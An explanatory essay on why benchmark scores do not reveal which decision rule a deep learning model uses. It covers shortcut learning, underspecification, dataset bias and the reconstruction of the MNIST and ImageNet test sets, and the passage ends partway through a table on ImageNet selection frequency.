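# Lack of transparency in evaluation datasets and why it hides what deep learning models decide on

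## What a benchmark score measures

Machine learning researchers judge a model mostly by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with agreed answers. For many benchmarks, nobody fully knows how the examples and answers were produced, or which features of an example predict its answer. A model can then score highly by a method the benchmark's makers never intended, and nobody can tell from the score which method it used.

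In a task such as naming the animal in a photograph, the photograph is the input and the animal's name is the label. A deep learning model is a neural network with many layers of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs agree with the labels on a training set. No one writes a description of a cow or a coyote into the network. The test set contains other labelled photographs that are not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test items for which the output matches the label, and the error rate is the share for which it does not. The makers usually create both sets by dividing a single collection at random, which is called a random split. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this division of the data as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

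*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the parts of a benchmark as a learning problem, a standard dataset split in two, a metric such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. DARPA, the American defence research agency, made benchmarking a norm in the late 1980s because it needed a way to check for progress after years of unfulfilled promises about machine vision and translation.

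The score has an exact statistical meaning. Write f for the model, (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) for the n test inputs with their labels, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate on the test set is then

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

and it serves as an estimate of the expected error

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

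the average over all the examples that the same source could ever supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the conditions for the estimate to be valid. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; the items must be independent draws from one and the same distribution; and there must be enough of them. The last condition is often the easiest to meet. If a model gets 90% of 10,000 independent items right, the usual 95% confidence interval reaches only about 0.6 of a percentage point to either side.

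A held-out score is therefore a reliable but fairly narrow measure of how often the model will err on new examples from the same source. It also lets researchers compare models on that problem, but it contains no information about how a model arrives at its answers.

### The rule behind the score

Every trained model follows a decision rule, a relation between input features and output. Suppose somebody builds a benchmark for recognising cows from pictures that photographers upload and annotators label. Photographers mostly meet cows on pasture, so both the animal's shape and the grass predict the label. Any input feature that helps predict the label in a given dataset is a cue. The process that produced the examples and labels, including every relation between input features and labels, is the dataset's generating structure. The makers want a high score to show that the model recognises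 the animal's body, which is their intended rule.

If 95 of every 100 cow pictures show grass and only 5 of every 100 other pictures do, a model that answers "cow" whenever it finds grass is right 95% of the time. This decision rule is a shortcut, meaning that it scores well on the benchmark by using cues other than the intended ones and fails where those cues no longer hold. Splitting the data randomly cannot expose the shortcut, because grass is as common behind the cows in the test set as in the training set.

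Real systems fail in this way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an Alpine pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and did not include "cow".

In their main experiment, Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from twenty camera traps, fixed cameras in the American Southwest that fire when something warm or moving passes. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. With empty frames left out, the error rate was 19.06% at the training sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the region and the species were the same. The overall mix of species was also similar, so they doubt that class frequencies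 explain the gap. But each site had its own mix, so anything that identifies a site, such as a certain bush or the tint of the flash, is also a cue to the species.

The classifier may have relied on more than the background. When the researchers cropped the images to the animal, removing most of the background, error fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but it was still more than twice as high at the new sites. Lighting, camera type, viewpoint and the scenery left inside the crop could all have contributed. The experiment shows that the classifier's rule depended on something about the sites, but it doesn't identify what that was.

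This matters little to a ranger whose cameras stay where they are, because the score at familiar sites is largely the relevant one for her. But data from the same source can still change over time. Beery and colleagues put alternate days into training and testing because splitting the data at a single date made the task harder, as vegetation and animal populations changed with the seasons.

### Public, documented, known

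People call a dataset transparent for at least three reasons, which are easily confused. The files may be public, so that anyone can download the images and labels. The makers may have documented where the examples came from, who labelled them and which items they threw out. Or somebody may know the dataset's generating structure, meaning the rule that links input to label and every other relation between the two. A dataset is transparent in the sense that matters for decision rules only if this structure is fully known, usually because a program with a stated rule produced the data. In an opaque dataset, users know the structure only partly or not at all, even if the files are public.

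The documentation for the camera-trap images is excellent by ordinary standards, but nobody could derive from it a complete list of the visual features that go with "bobcat" at a given site. Anyone can download the images. The paper names the agencies that supplied them, explains that biologists sorted them by species and that at least three paid workers drew boxes around the animals in each image, and charts the species at every site. It also lists six nuisances, from motion blur to camouflage.

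The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) sorts unwanted correlations by their origin. Some exist in the world before anyone collects data. For example, waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do. Others enter through the sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature (the survey mentions a real image classifier that relied on photographers' tags). A careful record of the collection might reveal the signature, but it is much less likely to list correlations that the collectors did not create and may never have noticed. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) notes that the source of such bias is not necessarily known, and that the bias can deceive even experienced researchers.

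The transparency of the model is a separate matter. An engineer can know every parameter of a network and still be unable to tell from them what rule it uses to make decisions. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) calls this the black-box problem and assigns it to explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable. Even when researchers know the true explanation for the training data, a model may fit that data by following a different rule. The same paper reports a view that training on such data makes a black-box model transparent, but that claim is too strong.

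*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment with simple images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would use shape. A small three-layer network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the locations, because it had learned where the objects were. Knowing the data fully gave the researchers a short list of candidate rules and a way to choose between them, though it did not make the network itself readable.

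### A weak thesis and a strong one

The weak form of the argument about opaque datasets is that a score alone does not show which decision rule a model follows. This is almost a matter of logic. If two rules give the same answer on every test item, they receive the same score, and adding more items of the same kind will not separate them as long as the rules keep agreeing. Geirhos and colleagues draw this conclusion from the stars and moons example, where nobody can tell from test images in the training distribution whether a model uses shape, location or pixel count.

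Inferring a model's rule from its score requires an added assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. To infer that a model recognises cows by their bodies, one must assume that no other available rule scores as well on these photographs. Researchers rarely state that assumption, let alone test it. *Shortcuts* (2020), an essay in The Gradient by three of the shortcut-learning researchers, suggests that it goes unnoticed because people tacitly suppose that a system that performs like a human must also work like one.

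Tests on natural data can reveal some of the cues a network uses, but investigators cannot be certain that they have considered every candidate. Beery and colleagues used natural camera-trap photographs to discover that their classifier relied on features of particular sites, which is partial knowledge of its decision rule. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) write in *Investigating Neural Architectures by Synthetic Dataset Design* that natural data contain complex unknown statistical cues. This premise is plausible, and the camera traps support it, but it does not justify the strong thesis that one cannot know from natural data which cues a network uses. An investigator can still show that a network depends on a cue she has thought of, although she cannot rule out a cue nobody has thought of by testing on data that always contain it.

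### A horse, then twelve datasets

Psychologists met this problem before computer scientists did. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Hans seemed to read, spell and calculate, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the tests that explained the horse's performance. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, and 8% of the time when nobody present did. For sums, he got 29 out of 31 right in the first case and 3 out of 31 in the second. In tests with large blinders, he answered 89% correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, which showed that the help was visual. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after posing a problem, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly at the right count, which stopped it.

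Hans's ordinary demonstrations resembled a random split. The cue was present in all of them, so a hundred more would have strengthened belief in his arithmetic without testing it. Removing the cue also required care. When Pfungst used smaller blinders, he could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had peeked, and 72% of the answers in those trials were right. If he had counted these trials as ones without sight, as the owner did, he would have concluded that Hans needed no visual signs.

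Machine learning researchers have studied this concern as dataset bias. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. To check whether this was only because some collections had more streets and others more landscapes, they repeated the test using only cropped cars from five collections. The classifier still reached 61%, against a chance level of 20%. The car images also differed between collections, with more side views in one and more racing cars in another.

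They also trained classifiers to find cars on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Scores (average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above the rest) averaged 53.4% on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the other five. Each dataset counts toward both averages, so differences in difficulty between datasets largely cancel out.

The term "shortcut learning" became common with a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, who argued that many separate failures of deep learning were cases of one phenomenon. Datasets had grown enormously by then, but their size and variety had not removed the peculiarities that distinguish one from another. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test of whether a network can tell which dataset an image came from, using three huge modern collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp.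 A network correctly named the source of 84.7% of unseen images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several pretend datasets at random from one real dataset, and the network found no pattern that carried over to new images.

The label in this game is the name of a collection, so the result shows that images contain many usable cues, but not that any object classifier relies on them. The result also bears directly on documentation, because the origins of these collections are on record. YFCC consists of Flickr photographs, and DataComp consists of pictures from a crawl of the web. Liu and He knew this and expected some bias, but the networks still did better than they expected. Researchers have since applied the same test to other kinds of images, including fifteen public sets of brain scans. *What Are We Really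 Measuring?* (2026) still describes dataset bias as one of the field's significant challenges.

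## Why many decision rules can earn the same score

A small example with invented numbers shows how little a test set may do to tell the intended rule from a shortcut.

### Two cues and a thousand test items

Suppose half the items in a benchmark are labeled 1, for "cow", and the other half are labeled 0. The intended cue c, the shape of the animal, always equals the label. A second cue s, the grass, differs from the label with a small probability e. A model that follows c gets every item right, and one that follows s gets a fraction 1 − e of them right on average.

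Let e be 0.002 and let the test set have n = 1,000 items. "Follow s" then has an expected accuracy of 99.8%, and the two rules give different answers on about ne = 2 items. A test item on which two candidate rules give different answers is a separating example. Some test sets will have no separating examples at all, with probability

$$(1-e)^n = 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135,$$

so about one test set in seven gives both models a perfect score. In the others the gap is usually a few tenths of a percentage point, which looks like noise.

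Now suppose that half the cows and half the other animals have grass behind them, so that s is independent of the label. "Follow c" still scores 100%, but "follow s" drops to 50%, no better than chance. The two models scored almost the same on the first test set because it contained hardly any items on which they differ.

A larger test set from the same source helps only a little. With 50,000 items, about 100 would be separating examples, enough to rule out chance as the cause of the difference, but the scores would still be 100% and 99.8%.

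The example also favors the intended rule, because it assumes that a model can read c without error. In real photographs, bushes can hide part of an animal's shape. If a network misjudges the shape in 3% of photographs while the grass misleads it in only 0.2%, the shortcut earns the higher score. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this among the reasons why models learn shortcuts, which they tend to do when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

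### Counting the rules that fit

A model can also combine the cues. If c and s always agree in the data, only two of the four combinations occur. A rule that fits the data must output 0 when both cues are absent and 1 when both are present. It can output either value for each of the other two combinations, so four different rules fit.

| Rule | Neither cue | Both cues | Shape only (cow on a beach) | Grass only (horse on a pasture) |
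|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Require both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Testing the model on a picture of a cow on a beach rules out half of this list. If the model answers "cow", it may be following the shape or accepting either cue, and telling those two rules apart requires a picture like a horse on a pasture.

For d binary cues there are 2<sup>d</sup> combinations. If the cues always agree, the data contain two of them, and a rule is free to answer 0 or 1 on each of the remaining 2<sup>d</sup> − 2. The number of rules that fit perfectly is therefore

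$$2^{\,2^d-2},$$

which gives 4 rules for two cues, 64 for three and 16,384 for four. With five cues there are more than a billion. Cues in real data rarely agree without exception, so the rules will mostly have slightly different scores instead of identical ones, as in the example with e = 0.002.

### How far apart two accurate rules can be

High scores do limit how much two rules can differ on data from the same source. Let f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> have error rates e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> on the test distribution. Wherever they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so

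$$P(f_1 \neq f_2) \;\le\; P(f_1 \text{ wrong}) + P(f_2 \text{ wrong}) \;=\; e_1 + e_2.$$

Two models with 99% accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 2% of such items, however differently they work inside. The inequality limits disagreement only on the test distribution. "Follow c" and "follow s" disagree on 0.2% of the original photographs, on half of those with rearranged backgrounds, and on every photograph of a cow on a beach or a horse on a pasture.

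### What complex models add

One of the 64 rules for three cues is parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of cues is present and 0 otherwise. It fits the data perfectly, since zero is even and three is odd. A linear model cannot express parity. Such a model adds up the weights of the cues that are present and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t. Parity is 0 when no cue is present, so t cannot be negative. It is 1 when exactly one cue is present, so each weight must exceed t. Any two weights then also add up to more than t, so the model outputs 1 for two cues, where parity is 0.

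A linear model can express all four rules for two cues, 33 of the 64 rules for three cues, and fewer than 1,000 of the 16,384 rules for four cues. A sufficiently large neural network can express them all, so choosing a network keeps the candidates that a linear model would exclude.

It is also harder to see which rule a deep network has learned by looking inside it. In a linear model with named inputs, each weight shows how much a cue counts. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, notes that the weights of a deep network are equally open to inspection, but that people generally cannot read them this way.

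### Underspecification

Underspecification means that several decision rules fit the training data and the test score equally well. Being able to read a model's weights does not remove the problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) begins with models that have only a few parameters. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it the Rashomon effect in 2001.

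Their first example is a textbook model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference. β = 0.5 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 per day with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. The researchers generated their data from the model itself, so neither noise nor a wrong choice of model caused the ambiguity.

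They then built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so a model can use any one variant to represent its cluster, and each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. The models did about equally well on British participants like those in the training data. Their scores varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

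#### Networks that differ only in their seed

The researchers could not write down the rival rules for deep networks, so they produced them by varying the random choices made in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and produced 30 versions by varying the random choices in its final training stage.

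All the models were then given stress tests, which are designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary test set does not examine. Some used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial corruption. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
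|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread between ResNet-50 models was about twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a model's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. The seed had affected how the models handled corrupted images, which the benchmark did not measure.

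But the table also shows that pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 models by similar amounts. The average drop was 56 percentage points, and changing the seed moved the result only two or three points around that average. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut earns the best score on the training distribution, so every training run should go wrong in the same way. Because the models shared most of the loss, seeds explain only a small part of these failures.

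Two of these ResNet-50 models, each with an error rate of 24.1%, could disagree on up to 48.2% of ImageNet. An average pair disagreed on 16.0%, far less than the roughly 37% that independent mistakes would produce, so the models mostly failed on the same pictures. On ObjectNet, an average pair disagreed on 50.9%. The choice of object categories explains only part of that increase, because an average pair disagreed on just 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

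#### Text and hospital records

The same team trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's scores agreed well with human ratings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. In the stress test, the models compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman. The difference between the two similarity scores correlated with the real share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. The team trained another 100 versions to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores were almost useless for predicting how they did on items where overlapping words no longer give the answer away.

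Hospital records provide evidence that models can rely on a cue they don't need to score well. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks (three types, with five random seeds each) to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. The time of a blood test may reflect the ward's routine as well as the state of the patient's kidneys. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the models did worse and their scores varied more. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

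When several decision rules earn the same score, an additional requirement can determine which one to use. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines this approach in a prostate cancer risk model, where the requirements come from what clinicians expect of such a model.

One result in the 2020 paper is less certain than others. Ten skin-condition classifiers appeared to differ in how well they worked for patients with different skin types, but the variation clearly exceeded sampling noise for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03), and the paper calls that analysis exploratory. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, presents the finding without this qualification.

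### Naming the rules that networks learned

A spread in stress-test scores shows that models differ, but not which rules they use. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, removed that uncertainty by designing data that two known rules fit perfectly. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort strings of brackets into two classes. One rule, EQUAL-COUNT, accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other, NESTED, also requires that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither.

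All 270 networks scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 separating examples, which are strings such as ")(" that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Most networks fell into two groups, one accepting nearly all of these strings and the other rejecting most of them. Networks with two or three layers could end up in either group, depending on the training settings and the seed. Single-layer networks never learned NESTED.

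A small third group accepted a separating example whenever it began with an opening bracket. This rule gets half of the negative cases wrong on ordinary strings, so these networks must have been doing something else there. The researchers suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data. If so, even a correct account of how a model handles ordinary test items may not apply to unfamiliar ones.

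In a second experiment, 79 small language models turned statements into questions, and the training sentences were consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. These models also split into two groups. Both tasks are artificial and the networks are tiny. Li and colleagues note that random variation has less influence in larger models but does not disappear.

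#### Searching for rivals on purpose

Changing the seed explores only a few of the rules that fit. D'Amour and colleagues expected a wider search to find many more, and Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, attempted one with METABRIC, a collection of gene measurements from breast tumours. They trained each new network θ to minimise

$$\lambda(\theta) + \alpha \sum_{i} \frac{1}{1+\delta(\theta_i,\theta)},$$

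where λ is the usual training loss, α sets the strength of the penalty, and δ measures how far the new network's most important genes differ from those of an earlier network θ<sub>i</sub>. A network that relies on the same genes as its predecessors therefore pays a penalty.

Ten ordinary networks scored between 77.5% and 83.6% on the test set, and nine genes were among the top 25 in all of them. Three networks trained with the penalty scored between 78.2% and 82.2%, but their top-25 lists had no genes in common. A biologist who trained only ordinary networks might have concluded that the nine recurring genes were essential.

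The evidence is weaker than the preprint suggests. In its conclusion, Chak and Anderson describe the new lists as entirely disjoint from the ordinary networks' lists, but they report in their results that 26 of the 75 genes had appeared in those lists. They also judged a gene's importance by its first-layer weights, the same weights the penalty acted on. A network can compensate for a small weight in that layer with a larger one in a later layer, so the lists may exaggerate how much the networks differ.

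#### Picking a good seed

Training several models with the same procedure and keeping the one that does best on a stress test may not help, because that model may lose its advantage on new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. For networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation between the two test sets was as low as 31.1%, so a seed that did well on one could easily lose its advantage on the other.

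Variation between random seeds also makes it harder to rank models on leaderboards. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical model of false claims in medical imaging and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to say that one method beats another.

### Does training pick the right rule?

Training is not equally likely to produce each of the 16,384 rules for four cues. Defenders of benchmarks can fairly object that if training strongly favours a few sensible rules, the rest hardly matter.

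Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, provide good evidence for such a preference. They trained networks on functions of seven binary inputs, which allow 128 input strings. When the training set contained 64 of these strings, 2<sup>64</sup> functions (about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>) fit it perfectly. A learner that chose among those functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64 strings. The networks did far better, as long as the function they had to learn was simple.

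The researchers explain this by what a network computes before any training. If one sets its parameters at random, the probability of obtaining a particular function f falls roughly exponentially with its complexity,

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where K(f) measures how far one can compress the list of the function's outputs, and a and b are constants. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, by a factor that also grows exponentially with K, and the preference roughly cancels out their advantage in numbers. To check that the preference was really responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. Performance on simple targets got worse.

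This is a serious correction to the counting argument and probably makes many of the stranger rules irrelevant in practice. But the preference did not lead every network to the same rule. Networks trained from 1,000 random starting points learned many different functions, and the most common was typically simpler than the correct one.

A simple rule may also be wrong. "Follow c" and "follow s" are equally simple as functions of the two cues, but a network favours the cue it can compute more easily from the pixels, and a patch of green is probably easier than the outline of a cow. The network in the stars and moons experiment likewise settled on location, although shape would have worked as well. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* reverses the usual advice to prefer simple solutions, arguing that a simple solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is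 most likely a shortcut.

The preference also varies between networks. Li and colleagues found that weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, made two-layer transformers more likely to learn NESTED but made networks with one or three layers more likely to learn EQUAL-COUNT. Predicting the outcome of training from simplicity therefore requires first working out what counts as simple for that network.

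Different seeds often lead to much the same behaviour. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three language models that differ only in their seed, by checking whether they assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training condition, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 that compresses differences near chance level. In 90% of cases, the gap was at most 0.160. This supports the view that training tends to favour the same decision rules whatever the seed, but those rules may still be wrong, since all fifty ResNet-50 models did badly on pixelated images.

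Someone who gives this reply is also relying on more than the score, because they are making a claim about which rules training tends to produce, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### Is accurate prediction enough?

Many users don't need to know which rule a model uses. For the ranger whose cameras stay in place, two models that each make mistakes on 1% of her pictures can differ on at most 2% of them, so it hardly matters which one she installs.

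Duede extends the defence to science. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggested that a connection existed. They then measured which inputs most affected the network's predictions, found three, and used them to formulate a conjecture. Nobody had to trust the network, because mathematicians judge a conjecture by whether it can be proved.

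The ranger's 1% error rate is an average, however, and an average can hide a much higher error rate in a small group. In the example with e = 0.002, suppose that all of the shortcut's mistakes are on pictures of animals on beaches, and that these pictures make up 1% of the data. The error rate for that group is then 20%, even though the overall accuracy is 99.8% and the source has not changed.

An error rate also doesn't show which changes to the data source will matter. Moving a hospital's routine blood tests from the morning to the afternoon doesn't affect its patients' kidneys, but it changes a cue that the kidney models used. The staff would need to know something about the decision rule to tell whether such a change is harmless.

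Duede limits his defence to cases in which a network's output guides an investigation that somebody then completes by other means. Where the output is itself the finding, or the basis of a medical decision, he argues that past accuracy is not enough justification by the standards of most disciplines. Transformers trained on simulated planetary orbits, which a later section discusses, can predict the orbits well without having learned the law of gravitation. Someone who only wants predictions can use such a model for forecasts, but cannot infer from its score that it has learned gravitation, or from an image classifier's score that it recognises cows.

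## Finding out how a dataset was made

The history of a dataset can suggest which cues a model may have used to get its score. An investigator starts with records such as the paper that announced the dataset, the code that processed it, the instructions to annotators and any notes on individual items. From these she works out as much as she can about how the data was generated, then lists suspected cues to test later.

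### What to ask of the records

An investigation can begin by asking who or what produced the inputs, because a source usually leaves traces in the data. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* showed that a network can tell images from YFCC, CC and DataComp apart. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) links some of the differences to where the images came from. YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, probably because Flickr users upload landscapes and personal photos. CC and DataComp draw on web pages of all kinds, so they contain more advertisements, infographics and other digital graphics.

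The next step is to find out how the makers selected the items, including the search terms, the dates and the number of items per class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that ImageNet dates from the late 2000s and that cars and mobile phones have changed considerably since. A network could learn to recognise phones by features that only phones of that period had.

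She then asks who labelled the items and what instructions they had. ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures for each class through image searches and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers picked the pictures that showed the class, so they confirmed or rejected a proposed label rather than naming the object themselves. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle could therefore enter the dataset under either name, depending on which search had found it. A model can then use any difference between the two searches' results as a cue to the label.

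Readers especially need to know whether the classes come from different sources, because any trace of the source then predicts the label. A later section describes a collection of news articles with this problem, which can also arise when somebody photographs each object in a separate session. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which researchers cropped a small, seemingly blank patch of background from every image. Classifiers given only these patches still identified the objects more often than chance in all the datasets tested. The effect was much stronger in collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-20, than in collections of natural images from the web.

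Finally, she asks what the makers filtered out. DataComp images contain fewer distinct objects than those in the other two web collections, possibly because DataComp's makers kept pictures that resembled ImageNet, where one object tends to dominate. A filter can thus pass one dataset's peculiarities on to another. She also asks how the makers processed the images, since cropping, resizing and compression discard information too and may leave traces of their own.

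### The lost history of MNIST

These questions can be hard to answer even for a famous dataset. Researchers have tested models on MNIST's handwritten digits since 1994, but the exact steps that turned the original scans into MNIST images were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) set out to recover them. Bottou had co-written the first paper that mentioned MNIST, and three of the people behind the dataset shared what they knew.

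The 1994 paper described in two paragraphs how MNIST was made. The digits came from NIST, the American standards agency, whose training set contained the handwriting of 2,000 Census Bureau employees. Its test set, written by 500 high school students, was much harder to recognize. MNIST's makers mixed digits from both groups so that their own training and test sets would be alike. They prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 disappeared.

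The published recipe for choosing the digits produced a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero was a duplicate that the makers had removed. The description of the image processing was much vaguer and didn't explain how to crop the scans, which stray pixels to ignore or how to round coordinates when centring a digit. Yadav and Bottou found an unusual resizing routine in some old code and used it to rebuild the images. They compared the results with the originals and adjusted their procedure over several rounds. In the final version, 147 of the 60,000 training images were still one pixel out of place. Apart from that shift, the pixel that differed most in an image was typically off by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

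The reconstruction brought to light several facts that nobody had reported:

- A rounding error places the average digit half a pixel away from the centre of the image. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. The offset doesn't indicate which digit an image shows, but models evidently come to depend on it.
- Students wrote the first 5,001 test images, and just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are so clean that they add little to the total error. An overall error rate of 0.8% could therefore mean almost 1.6% on the students' digits.
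- MNIST has many more pixels with the value 128 than the rebuilt images do. Yadav and Bottou could not think of a simple procedure that would explain this.

Yadav and Bottou also rebuilt the 50,000 missing MNIST test digits, which no model had ever been tested on. A small convolutional network, the standard type for images, had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the recovered digits. The other models also did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the models ranked almost the same on both sets. Yadav and Bottou conclude that 25 years of repeated use had damaged the test set far less than people feared. This supports using MNIST to rank models, but it reveals little about their decision rules, because the missing digits came from the same source as the others and presumably contained the same cues.

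### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet had no unused test images, so Recht and colleagues made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, reused the original instructions and task format, and ended up with 10,000 images. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes.

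Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation between the two ImageNet scores well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ into three parts. D and D′ stand for the distributions from which the two test sets come, and L for the error rate:

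$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The last term, sampling error, is at most about one point in either direction for 10,000 images. The first is the advantage models gain when researchers tune them on the test set for years. If that were the main cause, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained slightly more, since the slope of the line is greater than 1. That leaves the middle term, a difference between the old and new images.

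The researchers traced much of this difference to how they used selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its class. They built three versions of the test set from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed incorrect images from each by hand. The versions differed only in how the team used selection frequency to choose ten pictures per class.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Mean selection frequency | Change in mean accuracy from the original test set |
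|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

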